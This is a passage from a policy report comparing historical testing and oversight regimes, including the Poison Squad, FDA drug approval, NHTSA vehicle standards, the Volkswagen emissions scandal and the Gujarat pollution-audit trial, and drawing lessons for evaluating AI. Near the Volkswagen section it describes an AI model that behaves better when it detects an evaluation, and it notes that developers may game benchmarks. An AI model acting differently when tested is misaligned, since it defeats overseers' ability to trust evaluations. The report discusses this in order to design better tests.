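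Each side found serious faults in the other's work. The pamphlet quotes a professor who had reanalysed Wiley's benzoate trial and concluded that eleven of the twelve men already had some physical complaint. Reed counted more than 140 departures from normal health in the Board's trials that the investigators blamed on something other than benzoate. They attributed one man's depression to cleaning a morgue, another man's abnormal urine to a wrestling match, diarrhoea in Chicago to cold weather, and stomach trouble in New Haven to hot weather. Reed was campaigning against benzoate, so his count may be too high, but without a comparison group the Board could not rule out benzoate as a cause, just as Wiley could not rule out influenza.

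Later evidence favours the Board on benzoate. WHO's *Toxicological evaluation of some food additives* (1974) cites the Board's New Haven trial, along with many animal studies, and finds a very large margin of safety. Its acceptable intake is equivalent to about 350 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult, slightly above the Board's lowest dose. The FDA now classes sodium benzoate as generally safe and limits it to 0.1% of a food by weight, according to *Cadence discovery*, the protocol for a clinical trial of the substance. The Board and the Bureau both reached an unfavourable verdict on copper sulphate.

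The Board's example suggests that such work did not need a single agency. Scientists from separate universities, using public money and a shared set of questions, ran a feeding trial in three cities at once. The trial was shorter than Wiley's programme and covered only one additive. It was also expensive. Reed puts the cost of the report at nearly $100,000, though a government would have paid in either case. The Bureau's advantage was continuity, since it kept the same staff and kitchen for five years and tested one substance after another.

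The second test was also useful because it corrected an apparent mistake about benzoate. But it had the same main weaknesses as the first. Both teams chose healthy young men, neither followed them for years, and neither had a proper comparison group. Both tests could have missed a slow effect on the kidneys, which Wiley feared.

Much of the quarrel was about the burden of proof. Wiley wanted preservatives kept out of food unless they were clearly harmless, while the Board reported that it had found no harm. More experiments by either team would not have settled which standard the government should use, and the 1906 Act could be read to support either.

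The government also wasted some of the benefit of having two testers. According to Wiley, the Department stopped the Bureau's investigations once the Board existed and refused to publish his reports on copper and saltpetre. The benzoate report appeared only because an editor misunderstood an instruction to hold it back. Copper was banned only after the Board's study, which came three years after the Bureau's, and food makers could use it freely until then. When Indiana defended its benzoate ban in court, the Secretary would not let Bureau staff testify because, by Wiley's account, the Department was on the other side.

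Wiley's account is angry, but Distillations, a history of science magazine, also describes the Secretary suppressing his reports. Outside testers therefore did not protect against political control while one official chose the questions and decided who could publish.

Historians also disagree about Wiley's motives. Coppin and High argue in *The Politics of Purity* that he was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from regulation, and that the 1906 Act helped him build up his Bureau. Rees holds in *The Chemistry of Fear* that critics were right to question some of his motives and scientific conclusions. In 1908 Wiley pressed Roosevelt to ban saccharin when the evidence "remained inconclusive", according to the Science History Institute's *The Pursuit of Sweet*. An agency that campaigns for a law, enforces it and judges the science has its own reasons to find danger, even without industry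 influence.

### How drug approval came about

Under the 1906 Act, companies did not need approval before selling a drug. The government could seize a product or prosecute its maker if the label was false, but it usually had to find the problem first. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the Act a year later to cover such claims, but officials had to prove that the maker intended to defraud customers, and according to the FDA history, they lost several cases against egregious products.

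In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company in Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, because the law didn't require toxicity tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

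The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally sixty days, the company could start selling the drug.

Thalidomide showed the limits of that rule. Doctors in many countries prescribed this sedative to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. In 1962 Congress required every new drug to have the FDA's positive approval and "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it worked for its stated use.

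These laws settled the question that had divided Wiley and the Board. Approval before sale requires the manufacturer to prove safety, as the AI Now Institute, a US research group, emphasises. The laws did not, however, make the FDA responsible for running the tests.

### Who does the testing today

A new drug normally passes through these steps:

1. The company, called the sponsor, tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials, and the agency has thirty days to stop the first one. An ethics board must also approve it.
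2. A phase 1 trial gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to study safety and dose. Phase 2 tries it on up to several hundred patients.
3. Before the largest trials, the sponsor and the FDA discuss the endpoints, the outcomes that will decide whether the drug works. An endpoint may be survival or, where survival takes too long to measure, a substitute such as the size of a tumour.
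4. In phase 3, hospitals and hired research firms test the drug on several hundred to several thousand patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The sponsor pays.
5. The sponsor submits its data and usually a fee of several million dollars. FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians examine the evidence and often repeat the company's calculations. Inspectors may visit trial sites and factories.
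6. The FDA may ask a committee of outside experts for a vote, which does not bind it. It then approves the drug or tells the sponsor what is missing. The goal for an ordinary application is a decision about a year after submission.

The sponsor pays the FDA much as a company pays an auditor, but it can't choose a more lenient reviewer. This avoids the main weakness of the auditee-pays model, which is that the company being checked chooses its checker. Fees could still make an agency too attentive to the industry as a whole. Congress has also tied the fees to review deadlines, and economists have studied how those deadlines affect drug safety.

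The three systems divide the functions of testing quite differently.

| Function | Poison Squad | Referee Board's benzoate trials | Drug approval today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Congress and the Department | The Department | The sponsor, which also pays the FDA a fee |
| Writing the methods | Bureau of Chemistry | The Board | The FDA, with the sponsor proposing the details |
| Running the tests | Bureau of Chemistry | Teams under three Board members | Hospitals and research firms working for the sponsor |
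| Judging the results | Bureau of Chemistry | The Board | The FDA |
| Checking the testers | Nobody formally | Nobody formally | FDA inspectors and ethics boards |
| Acting on a failure | The Department and the courts, after 1906 | The Department and the courts | The FDA and the courts |

Drug approval is a poor example of a single-agency design, although people often cite it as one. The FDA sets the standard, judges the evidence and can refuse approval, but others do most of the spending and run nearly all the experiments. The Poison Squad was far closer to a single-agency design, and regulators moved away from it as the number of products grew. An agency that ran every phase 3 trial itself would need many times the FDA's budget.

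This division works because the agency can refuse to approve a drug. A sponsor that hides data or runs a careless trial risks losing a product it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on, and it will need the same agency's approval for its next drug. An agency without the power to refuse could ask for the same evidence but would have far less influence over its quality.

### The review of older drugs

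The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The FDA didn't have enough specialists to judge whether these several thousand products worked. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to do most of the scientific assessment.

The Academy set up thirty panels of outside physicians and other experts, divided by type of drug. The panels reviewed company submissions, published studies and FDA files, and rated each claim on a scale from effective to ineffective. The FDA still made the final decisions. By 1984 it had found more than 2,200 products effective and more than 1,000 ineffective.

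The panels finished their main work within about three years, but the FDA took far longer to turn their ratings into decisions. Companies contested the findings, public health groups sued the agency for moving too slowly, and in 1972 a federal court imposed a timetable. Outside experts could help an agency review a backlog quickly, but the agency still needed legal authority and enough staff to defend thousands of decisions.

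This is probably a better model for AI than the Poison Squad in one respect. A government that suddenly has to assess many existing systems could borrow specialists for a few years under a common rating scale, and keep a smaller permanent staff to make and defend the decisions. However, most of the panels' evidence came from studies that others had already paid for, and the experts would have had much less to judge without them.

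### After approval

Even a large trial can miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take the drug, there is about a 74% chance that none of them will have the side effect. Companies must therefore report serious unexpected reactions to the FDA, while doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. In a recent example given by Weidinger and colleagues, reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

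Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many people took the product without trouble. The FDA's Sentinel system helps to address this by using health records and insurance claims. The FDA writes the question, and health insurers and hospital systems run the analysis on their own computers and send back summary results instead of patients' files. A central body chooses the method and many organisations carry it out, so the FDA gets results from millions of patients without building a single database.

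The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's powers are weaker once a drug is on sale. The agency can demand a warning or seek a withdrawal, but patients and doctors may already rely on the drug, and the company has income from it to protect. Central control is strongest at approval, but much of the evidence about a drug comes later, from thousands of separate places.

### Food: many agencies, few second checks

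Food oversight never became as centralised as drug approval. The Department of Agriculture inspects meat, poultry and some egg products, while the FDA covers most other food. For example, the FDA oversees frozen cheese pizza, but the Department of Agriculture is also involved if the pizza has pepperoni. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counts fifteen agencies that administer at least thirty food safety laws.

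GAO has kept food safety on its list of high-risk government programmes since 2007 and argues that the split causes inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and waste. Agriculture Department inspectors must be present whenever a slaughterhouse is operating, but FDA inspectors might visit a food factory only once in several years, even if its products carry similar risks. GAO long favoured a single food agency, though it has more recently asked for a national strategy to coordinate the existing ones.

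In 2005 GAO looked at seven countries, including Canada, Denmark and Ireland, that had merged their food safety bodies. Officials there generally thought the benefits outweighed the costs. But none had formally compared the new system's effectiveness with the old one's, so the evidence was mostly the opinion of people who worked in the merged agencies.

Opponents of a merger reply that it would take years, disrupt inspections in the meantime, and leave the different rules for meat and other foods in place unless Congress also rewrote the laws. Deciding where to put the new agency is also difficult. In 2018 the White House proposed moving the FDA's food safety work into the Department of Agriculture. Critics objected to giving this work to a department that also promotes the sale of farm products, and Congress did not adopt the plan.

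The American system shows that having many agencies does not guarantee many checks. The law divides food mainly by product, so each plant usually has one lead federal regulator. As a result, the country pays for two sets of inspectors but gets few independent second checks.

Some food ingredients may go on sale without any government safety review. A 1958 law requires FDA approval for new food additives but exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. Congress had ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind, but a company can also decide for itself that a new substance qualifies, using experts it has chosen and paid, without telling the FDA. Many companies notify the agency voluntarily, but it can't review decisions that companies don't report.

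In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore closing this route, and the agency put a proposal for compulsory notices on its list of planned rules. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* would go further and model the safety review of food on that of medicines. Compulsory notices would be a modest change, since companies could keep doing the assessments, but the FDA would at least know what to question. A public body can likewise demand evidence from AI developers that test their own models without taking over the tests.

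### High scores before two outbreaks

Supermarkets and food companies often require their suppliers to pass a private audit. The supplier commonly chooses and pays the auditor. Two American outbreaks led to heavy criticism of this practice.

In 2008 a private auditor rated a Georgia plant of the Peanut Corporation of America "superior". Within a year, salmonella in the company's products had made more than 700 people ill, and officials linked nine deaths to the outbreak. The company had received positive salmonella test results and shipped the products anyway. Kellogg, a customer, had relied on an audit that the Peanut Corporation paid for. Nestlé had twice sent its own inspectors to the company's plants and refused to buy from it.

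The difference between Nestlé and Kellogg fits the theory that certifiers serve whoever wants the certificate. Nestlé's inspectors worked for the company that would put the peanuts in its products, while Kellogg relied on a private auditor whose customer was the plant. Both checks were private, so public ownership can't explain why only one found the problem.

In July 2011 another auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100. Soon afterwards a listeria outbreak from its cantaloupes killed 33 people. The auditor had noted that the farm added no disinfectant to its wash water, but the scoring system still allowed a "superior" rating. The fault lay partly in the standard, since a stricter or more independent auditor might have given a similar score if the checklist assigned so few points to a dangerous practice.

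Public inspectors did no better in either case. Georgia officials had visited the peanut plant several times, partly on the FDA's behalf, and reported only minor problems. The FDA had not inspected Jensen Farms before the outbreak. Two disasters can't show how often private audits fail, because audits that prevent outbreaks don't lead to congressional reports. They do show that a high score can be nearly worthless when the auditor depends on the plant and nobody outside examines how the auditor arrived at the score.

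### Why AI is harder to approve than a drug

Drug approval relies on a medicine staying the same after its trials. A tablet sold years later has the same chemical composition as the one tested, and a factory inspector can confirm this. General-purpose AI models lack this stability, because a developer may change a model's training, instructions or software tools after a test, sometimes without changing the model's name. Regulators would have to define which changes are large enough to need a new approval, since requiring one for every change would be very slow and never requiring one would make the first approval meaningless.

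The FDA also approves a drug for particular uses in particular patients. Doctors can prescribe it for other purposes, but the sponsor still knows whom to recruit and what to measure. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses and users. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks that FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the underlying models. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, a regulator could require a trial with patients and count the dangerous answers, but a good result would give almost no information about the underlying model's other uses.

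Endpoints are also harder to choose for AI tests than for drug trials. Deaths, heart attacks and tumour sizes have fairly settled meanings, and decades of medical research help to show which short-term measures predict a patient's long-term health. For many AI risks, the link between a test score and later harm is still unknown. A poor official measure would cause every tester to miss the same problems, so several groups should develop and compare AI tests before any of them becomes the official endpoint. Testers may agree on a measure much sooner for a few dangers, such as an AI system giving clear instructions for making a nerve agent.

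The most obvious mismatch is probably time. A drug often spends years in human trials and then about another year in review. A leading AI laboratory that releases a new model about every two months would release about six during the review alone. Patents give drug companies years of sales to recover the cost of waiting, while a language model may soon be out of date. Any "FDA for AI" would have to review models much faster than the FDA reviews drugs, or limit its full review to dangers serious enough to justify the delay.

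## Historical cases: motor vehicles

In the United States, a car maker can sell a new model without any government safety test. Under this system of self-certification, the maker declares that the car meets federal standards, and the government checks some cars afterwards. Drugs, by contrast, need government approval before sale, and aircraft designs need a certificate before airlines can use them.

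The states regulated vehicle equipment until 1966, when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act after a campaign by Ralph Nader and others. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now enforces the act. Weidinger and colleagues present NHTSA as a model for AI evaluation and cite an estimate that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012.

### How the American system works

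The main steps come from *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's description of its compliance office, and *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Owens, 2025). James Owens is a former acting administrator of NHTSA who now works for Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company.

1. NHTSA writes a standard, which must be practicable, objective and relevant to safety. Most standards set a minimum result, such as a stopping distance, and leave the design to the maker.
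2. The agency publishes the procedure that its laboratories will follow to check that result. NHTSA holds that the procedure governs only its own tests, so a maker can rely on other evidence, such as computer simulations.
3. The maker certifies the car. If the certification is wrong, the maker may have to pay a penalty unless it took reasonable care.
4. Each year NHTSA chooses some models to check. It buys the cars from ordinary dealers and sends them to independent laboratories under contract.
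5. If a car fails, the maker can inspect it, check how the instruments were set up and question the laboratory's staff. The case may end in a recall or, after a public hearing, in a formal finding against the maker.
6. Separately, NHTSA crashes new cars and publishes safety ratings. It began doing this in 1979. A poor rating does not stop a sale, but it may put off buyers.
7. Once a car is on the road, NHTSA can investigate any defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even if no standard covers it. The maker must then repair the defect for free.

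NHTSA sets the test methods and judges the results, but others run the tests. Manufacturers run them before sale, and contractors run all the compliance tests afterwards. Because NHTSA publishes its procedures, laboratories with different owners can produce comparable results.

Buying from dealers also prevents a carmaker from supplying a specially prepared car. AI evaluators who test before release usually must test the version the developer gives them, so they would also need to check the version customers receive.

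Self-certification lets new designs reach the road quickly. Carmakers sold electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and automatic emergency braking long before any standard required them. But dangerous designs can be sold just as quickly, so the system depends on finding faults afterwards.

### What the 613,501 figure measures

The estimate comes from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a report by an NHTSA statistician. Since 1975 the agency had published 82 evaluations of particular standards and technologies. A typical evaluation compared crashes of cars built just before and just after a model gained a safety device.

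Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns would cut these deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Seat belts would cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510, and air bags would cut those by 25.3%, to 381. Together, the three devices would save 619 drivers.

The calculation starts with recorded deaths in modern cars and removes one technology at a time, newest first, to estimate how many people would have died without any of them. The order affects how much credit each device gets. Kahane credits seat belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official figure was 12,174, because its method removes only the belts and leaves the rest of the car unchanged.

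The estimate excludes the effects of safer roads, better medical care and campaigns against drunk driving. Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% from 1960 to 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction to vehicle technology and a 57% reduction to everything else. Multiplying the remaining risks, 0.44 × 0.43, leaves about 19% of the original risk.

This is a careful estimate of the effect of safety devices, but it can't isolate the effect of NHTSA, let alone that of centralised testing. It uses as its baseline a world in which cars stayed as they were in the 1950s, rather than one in which NHTSA never existed. Without NHTSA, makers would probably have added some of the devices anyway, and states or insurers might have demanded others.

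Kahane's total includes lives saved by equipment that makers installed before a standard required it, and by some that no standard ever required. It also includes 1,829 lives saved before 1968, when the first federal standards took effect. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of the lives saved, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Most cars already had belts in 1984, but many people didn't wear them. When states made wearing them compulsory, the yearly number of lives saved rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, an increase that no new test caused.

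Weidinger and colleagues also repeat Nader's claim that such programmes had saved more than 150,000 lives by 1985. Kahane's yearly figures add up to only about 61,000 through 1985. Nader may have counted other measures, but the gap is a reason to be careful with the larger number.

### The national record of fatal crashes

The evaluations depended on the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, and only the government had built such a database. It is meant to cover every fatal crash on American public roads since 1975. State employees take information from police reports, death certificates and other documents and enter it in a common format. NHTSA sets the definitions and combines the results.

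A common format matters because fatal crashes involving any one model are rare. A single state might have only a handful, too few to tell whether a new device works. An insurer mainly sees its own customers' crashes and may not want to share what it knows with competitors. The national record lets anyone compare car models across all states and several decades, and the insurers' own research institute uses it to calculate death rates by model.

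This is a stronger argument for a central body than the lives-saved estimate. The benefit comes from having one set of definitions and long-term funding, and it doesn't require one organisation to collect every report or do all the analysis. An AI incident record could work the same way, although it would also need figures on how much the systems are used, just as reports of drug side effects need figures on how many people take the drug.

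Public funding can still fall. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists a $150 million supplement for crash data in 2025 and none in the request for 2027. The agency's staff, counted as full-time posts, fell from 782 in 2025 to 590 in 2026, and the request for 2027 is 544, which would be a 30% cut in two years.

### The insurers' crash tests

In the government's frontal rating test, the full width of a car's front hits a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour. Many real crashes involve only part of the front, so a smaller area of the car's structure must absorb the impact. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began rating cars on this kind of crash in 1995, using a test in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour.

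In 2012 the Institute added a harder test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. Of the first eleven cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned one of the two best ratings. All eleven had been on sale legally, and many had done well in the older tests. Carmakers then redesigned their cars, although no federal rule required them to pass the new test.

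Like Nestlé's inspectors at the peanut plants, the Institute works for companies that lose money when a product fails, not for the companies that make it.

But the Institute's new crash test also had a gap, because it hit only the driver's side, and some makers strengthened only that side. In 2016 the Institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned the top rating for driver protection, and only one protected the passenger equally well. It then began rating the passenger side too. AI developers could similarly respond to a well-known benchmark by fixing little beyond what it measures.

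It is hard to say how many lives the Institute's tests have saved. Kahane's report describes NHTSA's evaluation of the 40% test as partial and lists the Institute's side-impact test as not evaluated. It is clearer that the Institute, an outside body, found weaknesses that the official ratings had missed.

### How a university team exposed Volkswagen

A different agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), regulates car emissions, and its rule is stricter because a maker needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a car. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that makers also test cars already in use, and that the EPA tests a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Neither certification nor these further tests revealed that Volkswagen was cheating.

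The discovery came from a project with a different aim. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, knew that European diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides (NOx) on the road than in the laboratory, and it wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars sold under the stricter American limits were cleaner. In late 2012 it asked for bids to test some of these American-market cars, and a team at West Virginia University won the contract. According to a presentation by a member of the team, *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* (Thiruvengadam, 2019), the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received $69,387.

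*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment that measured their exhaust on the road. Five routes in California covered a highway, three city centres and a hilly road. One of the Volkswagens also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Before choosing each car, the team checked its computer for fault codes and found none.

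California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, tested the two Volkswagens on rollers in its certification laboratory, so the researchers could compare the same cars in the laboratory and on the road.

| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit | NOx in the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 | Just over a third of the limit |
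| BMW X5 | At or below 1 on most routes, about 10 on the hilly one | Not tested there |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 times as much on its cleanest route as in the laboratory. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the laboratory test included a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines. The Passat did meet the limit on flat stretches of the long trip with the cruise control on.

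Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars, and their report did not accuse Volkswagen. Thiruvengadam stresses that the team's work led to the discovery of the illegal software, but that the team did not find it. California's regulator did much of the later investigation. Volkswagen first blamed a technical problem and offered a recall in December 2014. Regulators kept testing and refused to certify the company's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the company admitted in September 2015 to installing the software.

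Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci reports that the software was in nearly half a million cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide. The EPA had caught carmakers using such "defeat devices" since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973, so it had good reason to vary its tests.

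Having more laboratories run the official test would not have exposed the software, which was built to recognise that test. The university team succeeded because it measured something different. An AI model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation poses much the same problem, and the remedy is probably to use similar tests, ones that resemble ordinary use and that the developer can't predict.

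The case does not show that small outside teams can replace a regulator. The US Department of Energy had helped found the university's emissions centre in 1989, and the team borrowed a state laboratory for its most important comparison. The team could not make Volkswagen explain the results. The ICCT had commissioned the study for another purpose, so the discovery involved luck, which a testing system should not have to rely on.

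The researchers could obtain the cars without the maker's permission, an advantage that AI evaluators often lack. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can limit what outsiders do with it or close their accounts.

### Defects that the agency missed

General Motors fitted many small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position if a driver's knee bumped it or a heavy key ring pulled on it. The engine then stalled and the air bags lost power. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating air bags that had failed to open in these cars, citing four fatal crashes among other evidence. An agency panel saw no clear trend and declined, and the agency decided against an investigation again in 2010.

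NHTSA already had a Wisconsin state trooper's report linking one fatal crash to the General Motors ignition switch, but its staff did not make the connection. In 2013, an engineer hired by a dead driver's family compared switches from different years and found that General Motors had changed the part without changing its number, a crucial piece of evidence. Some of the company's engineers had known of the problem for about a decade when it began recalling the cars in February 2014. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

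The company hid the fault, so the agency was not solely to blame. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that NHTSA's defect office had collected poor data, analysed it badly and supervised its staff too little. A second public investigator might have looked at the same crashes and asked about the switch. There was none, so the panel's decision closed the matter unless someone outside the agency kept looking.

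In the Toyota case, NHTSA's main weakness was a lack of software specialists. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats or sticking pedals could make them accelerate. Some drivers and members of Congress suspected the electronics as well. NHTSA could not settle the question itself, so it asked NASA engineers for help. Over about ten months, they examined more than 280,000 lines of code. They found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases of acceleration, but said they could not prove that none existed. In 2013 an expert for crash victims criticised the software much more severely, and an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash.

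Borrowing specialists worked fairly well, as it had in the review of older drugs. But NHTSA began only after a public scandal, and a temporary team can't watch for later software faults.

### European type approval

In the European Union, a government authority must approve a type of car before the maker can sell it. Owens argues that such systems delay new technology, because a maker may have to wait for officials to write a standard for it. Despite this extra check, the European authorities also missed the software Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests.

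Part of the reason was how the EU divided the work. Before 2020, a maker could apply to the authority of any member state, and its approval was valid in all the others. The maker also chose and paid a "technical service", a company or institute that ran the tests or watched the maker run them. Authorities and technical services therefore had an incentive to be lenient to win the maker's business. Researchers have measured the effects of this incentive at private emissions-test stations.

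National governments also had reasons to protect their own industries. In 2016, German officials reported that a Fiat model seemed to reduce its emissions controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test lasted. Italy had approved the car and defended Fiat. German officials could complain to the European Commission, but they could not withdraw Italy's approval themselves.

Checks after sale were also weak. Yacobucci notes that EU emissions rules applied when a car was produced and did not include American-style tests of cars in use. As in American food oversight, having many authorities did not lead to many checks, because approval from one authority was enough for the whole EU market.

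| | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety | The maker certifies its own cars | NHTSA buys and tests some cars, and investigates defects |
| US emissions | The EPA issues a certificate, largely on the maker's data | The maker tests cars in use, and the EPA tests a few dozen more |
| EU before 2020 | One national authority approves the type, using a test service that the maker chose | Few checks, which varied by country |
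| EU since 2020 | As before, with closer supervision of authorities and test services | Every country must test some cars, and the Commission can test them too |

The new EU law took effect in September 2020 and gave more bodies the power to question an approval. Each country must now check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year. The Commission can order recalls and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. The EU did not create a single approval agency, and makers can still choose among national authorities.

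The EU also added road tests with portable equipment to type approval from 2017. Work on this had begun before the scandal. ICCT (2014), a study of 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, mentions a Commission working group that was already preparing such tests. The scandal made the change more urgent, but public and private researchers had already spent years developing the method.

### Automated driving

Self-driving cars have to meet the ordinary safety standards unless NHTSA exempts them. When Owens wrote in June 2025, no federal standard covered how well the software drives. NHTSA relies mainly on reports and recalls. A 2021 order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and the agency publishes the results. Owens warns that these figures can mislead because readers can't easily compare them with crashes of human-driven cars.

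States decide who may drive on their roads, and some extend this power to self-driving cars. In California, companies need one permit to test with a human driver in the car, then another to test without one, and finally a third for commercial use. They have to submit evidence of safety for each. In June 2025, 30 companies had permits to test with a driver, six to test without one, and three to operate commercially. A self-driving car that meets every federal requirement still needs California's permission to carry passengers there.

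Waymo, a sister company of Google, shows how these powers work together. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, after further incidents in construction zones, California barred its cars from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that one car had tried to pass a police car that was holding back traffic.

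Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country and filed two new recalls with NHTSA, both covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished the software update for this second problem on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. It also reports Waymo's position that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. That may well be true even if they handle roadworks badly, since a serious fault in a rare situation can have little effect on an average over millions of miles.

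A software recall can reach a whole fleet within days, whereas owners of ordinary cars may take months to visit a garage. But a quick repair does not always work. Waymo updated its cars in November 2025 to stop them from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA was examining happened after the company said the update was complete. A year later, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

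Approving one version of an AI model and then waiting for complaints would leave the same gap. Developers would need to record which version was in use during each incident, and someone other than the developer should repeat the relevant tests after a repair. These tests should include new situations, because an update might fix the reported case but fail in a slightly different one.

Owens proposes a shared collection of traffic scenarios to which every company would add unusual situations its cars have encountered. His employer would benefit from clear federal rules, but the idea makes sense regardless, because one company's near-miss could become a test for all the others. NHTSA could maintain the collection while carmakers, states and independent laboratories ran the tests. Some scenarios would have to stay secret, for the same reason as benchmark questions.

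## Field trials and natural experiments on public and private checking

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat hire and pay their own pollution auditors, much as European car makers hired the companies that tested their cars. In 2009 economists persuaded the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the plants and keep it for the rest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which is probably the best evidence on the auditee-pays model.

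### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. Highly polluting plants must submit a yearly report from a certified private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The safeguards look strict on paper, since audit teams must be recertified every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates.

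Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, for two years. For 233 of them, the rules changed in four ways:

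1. The researchers picked an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

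Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures.

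Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the smaller gap was not due to better auditors.

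About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). This estimate is less certain than the one for honest reporting. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also raise the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

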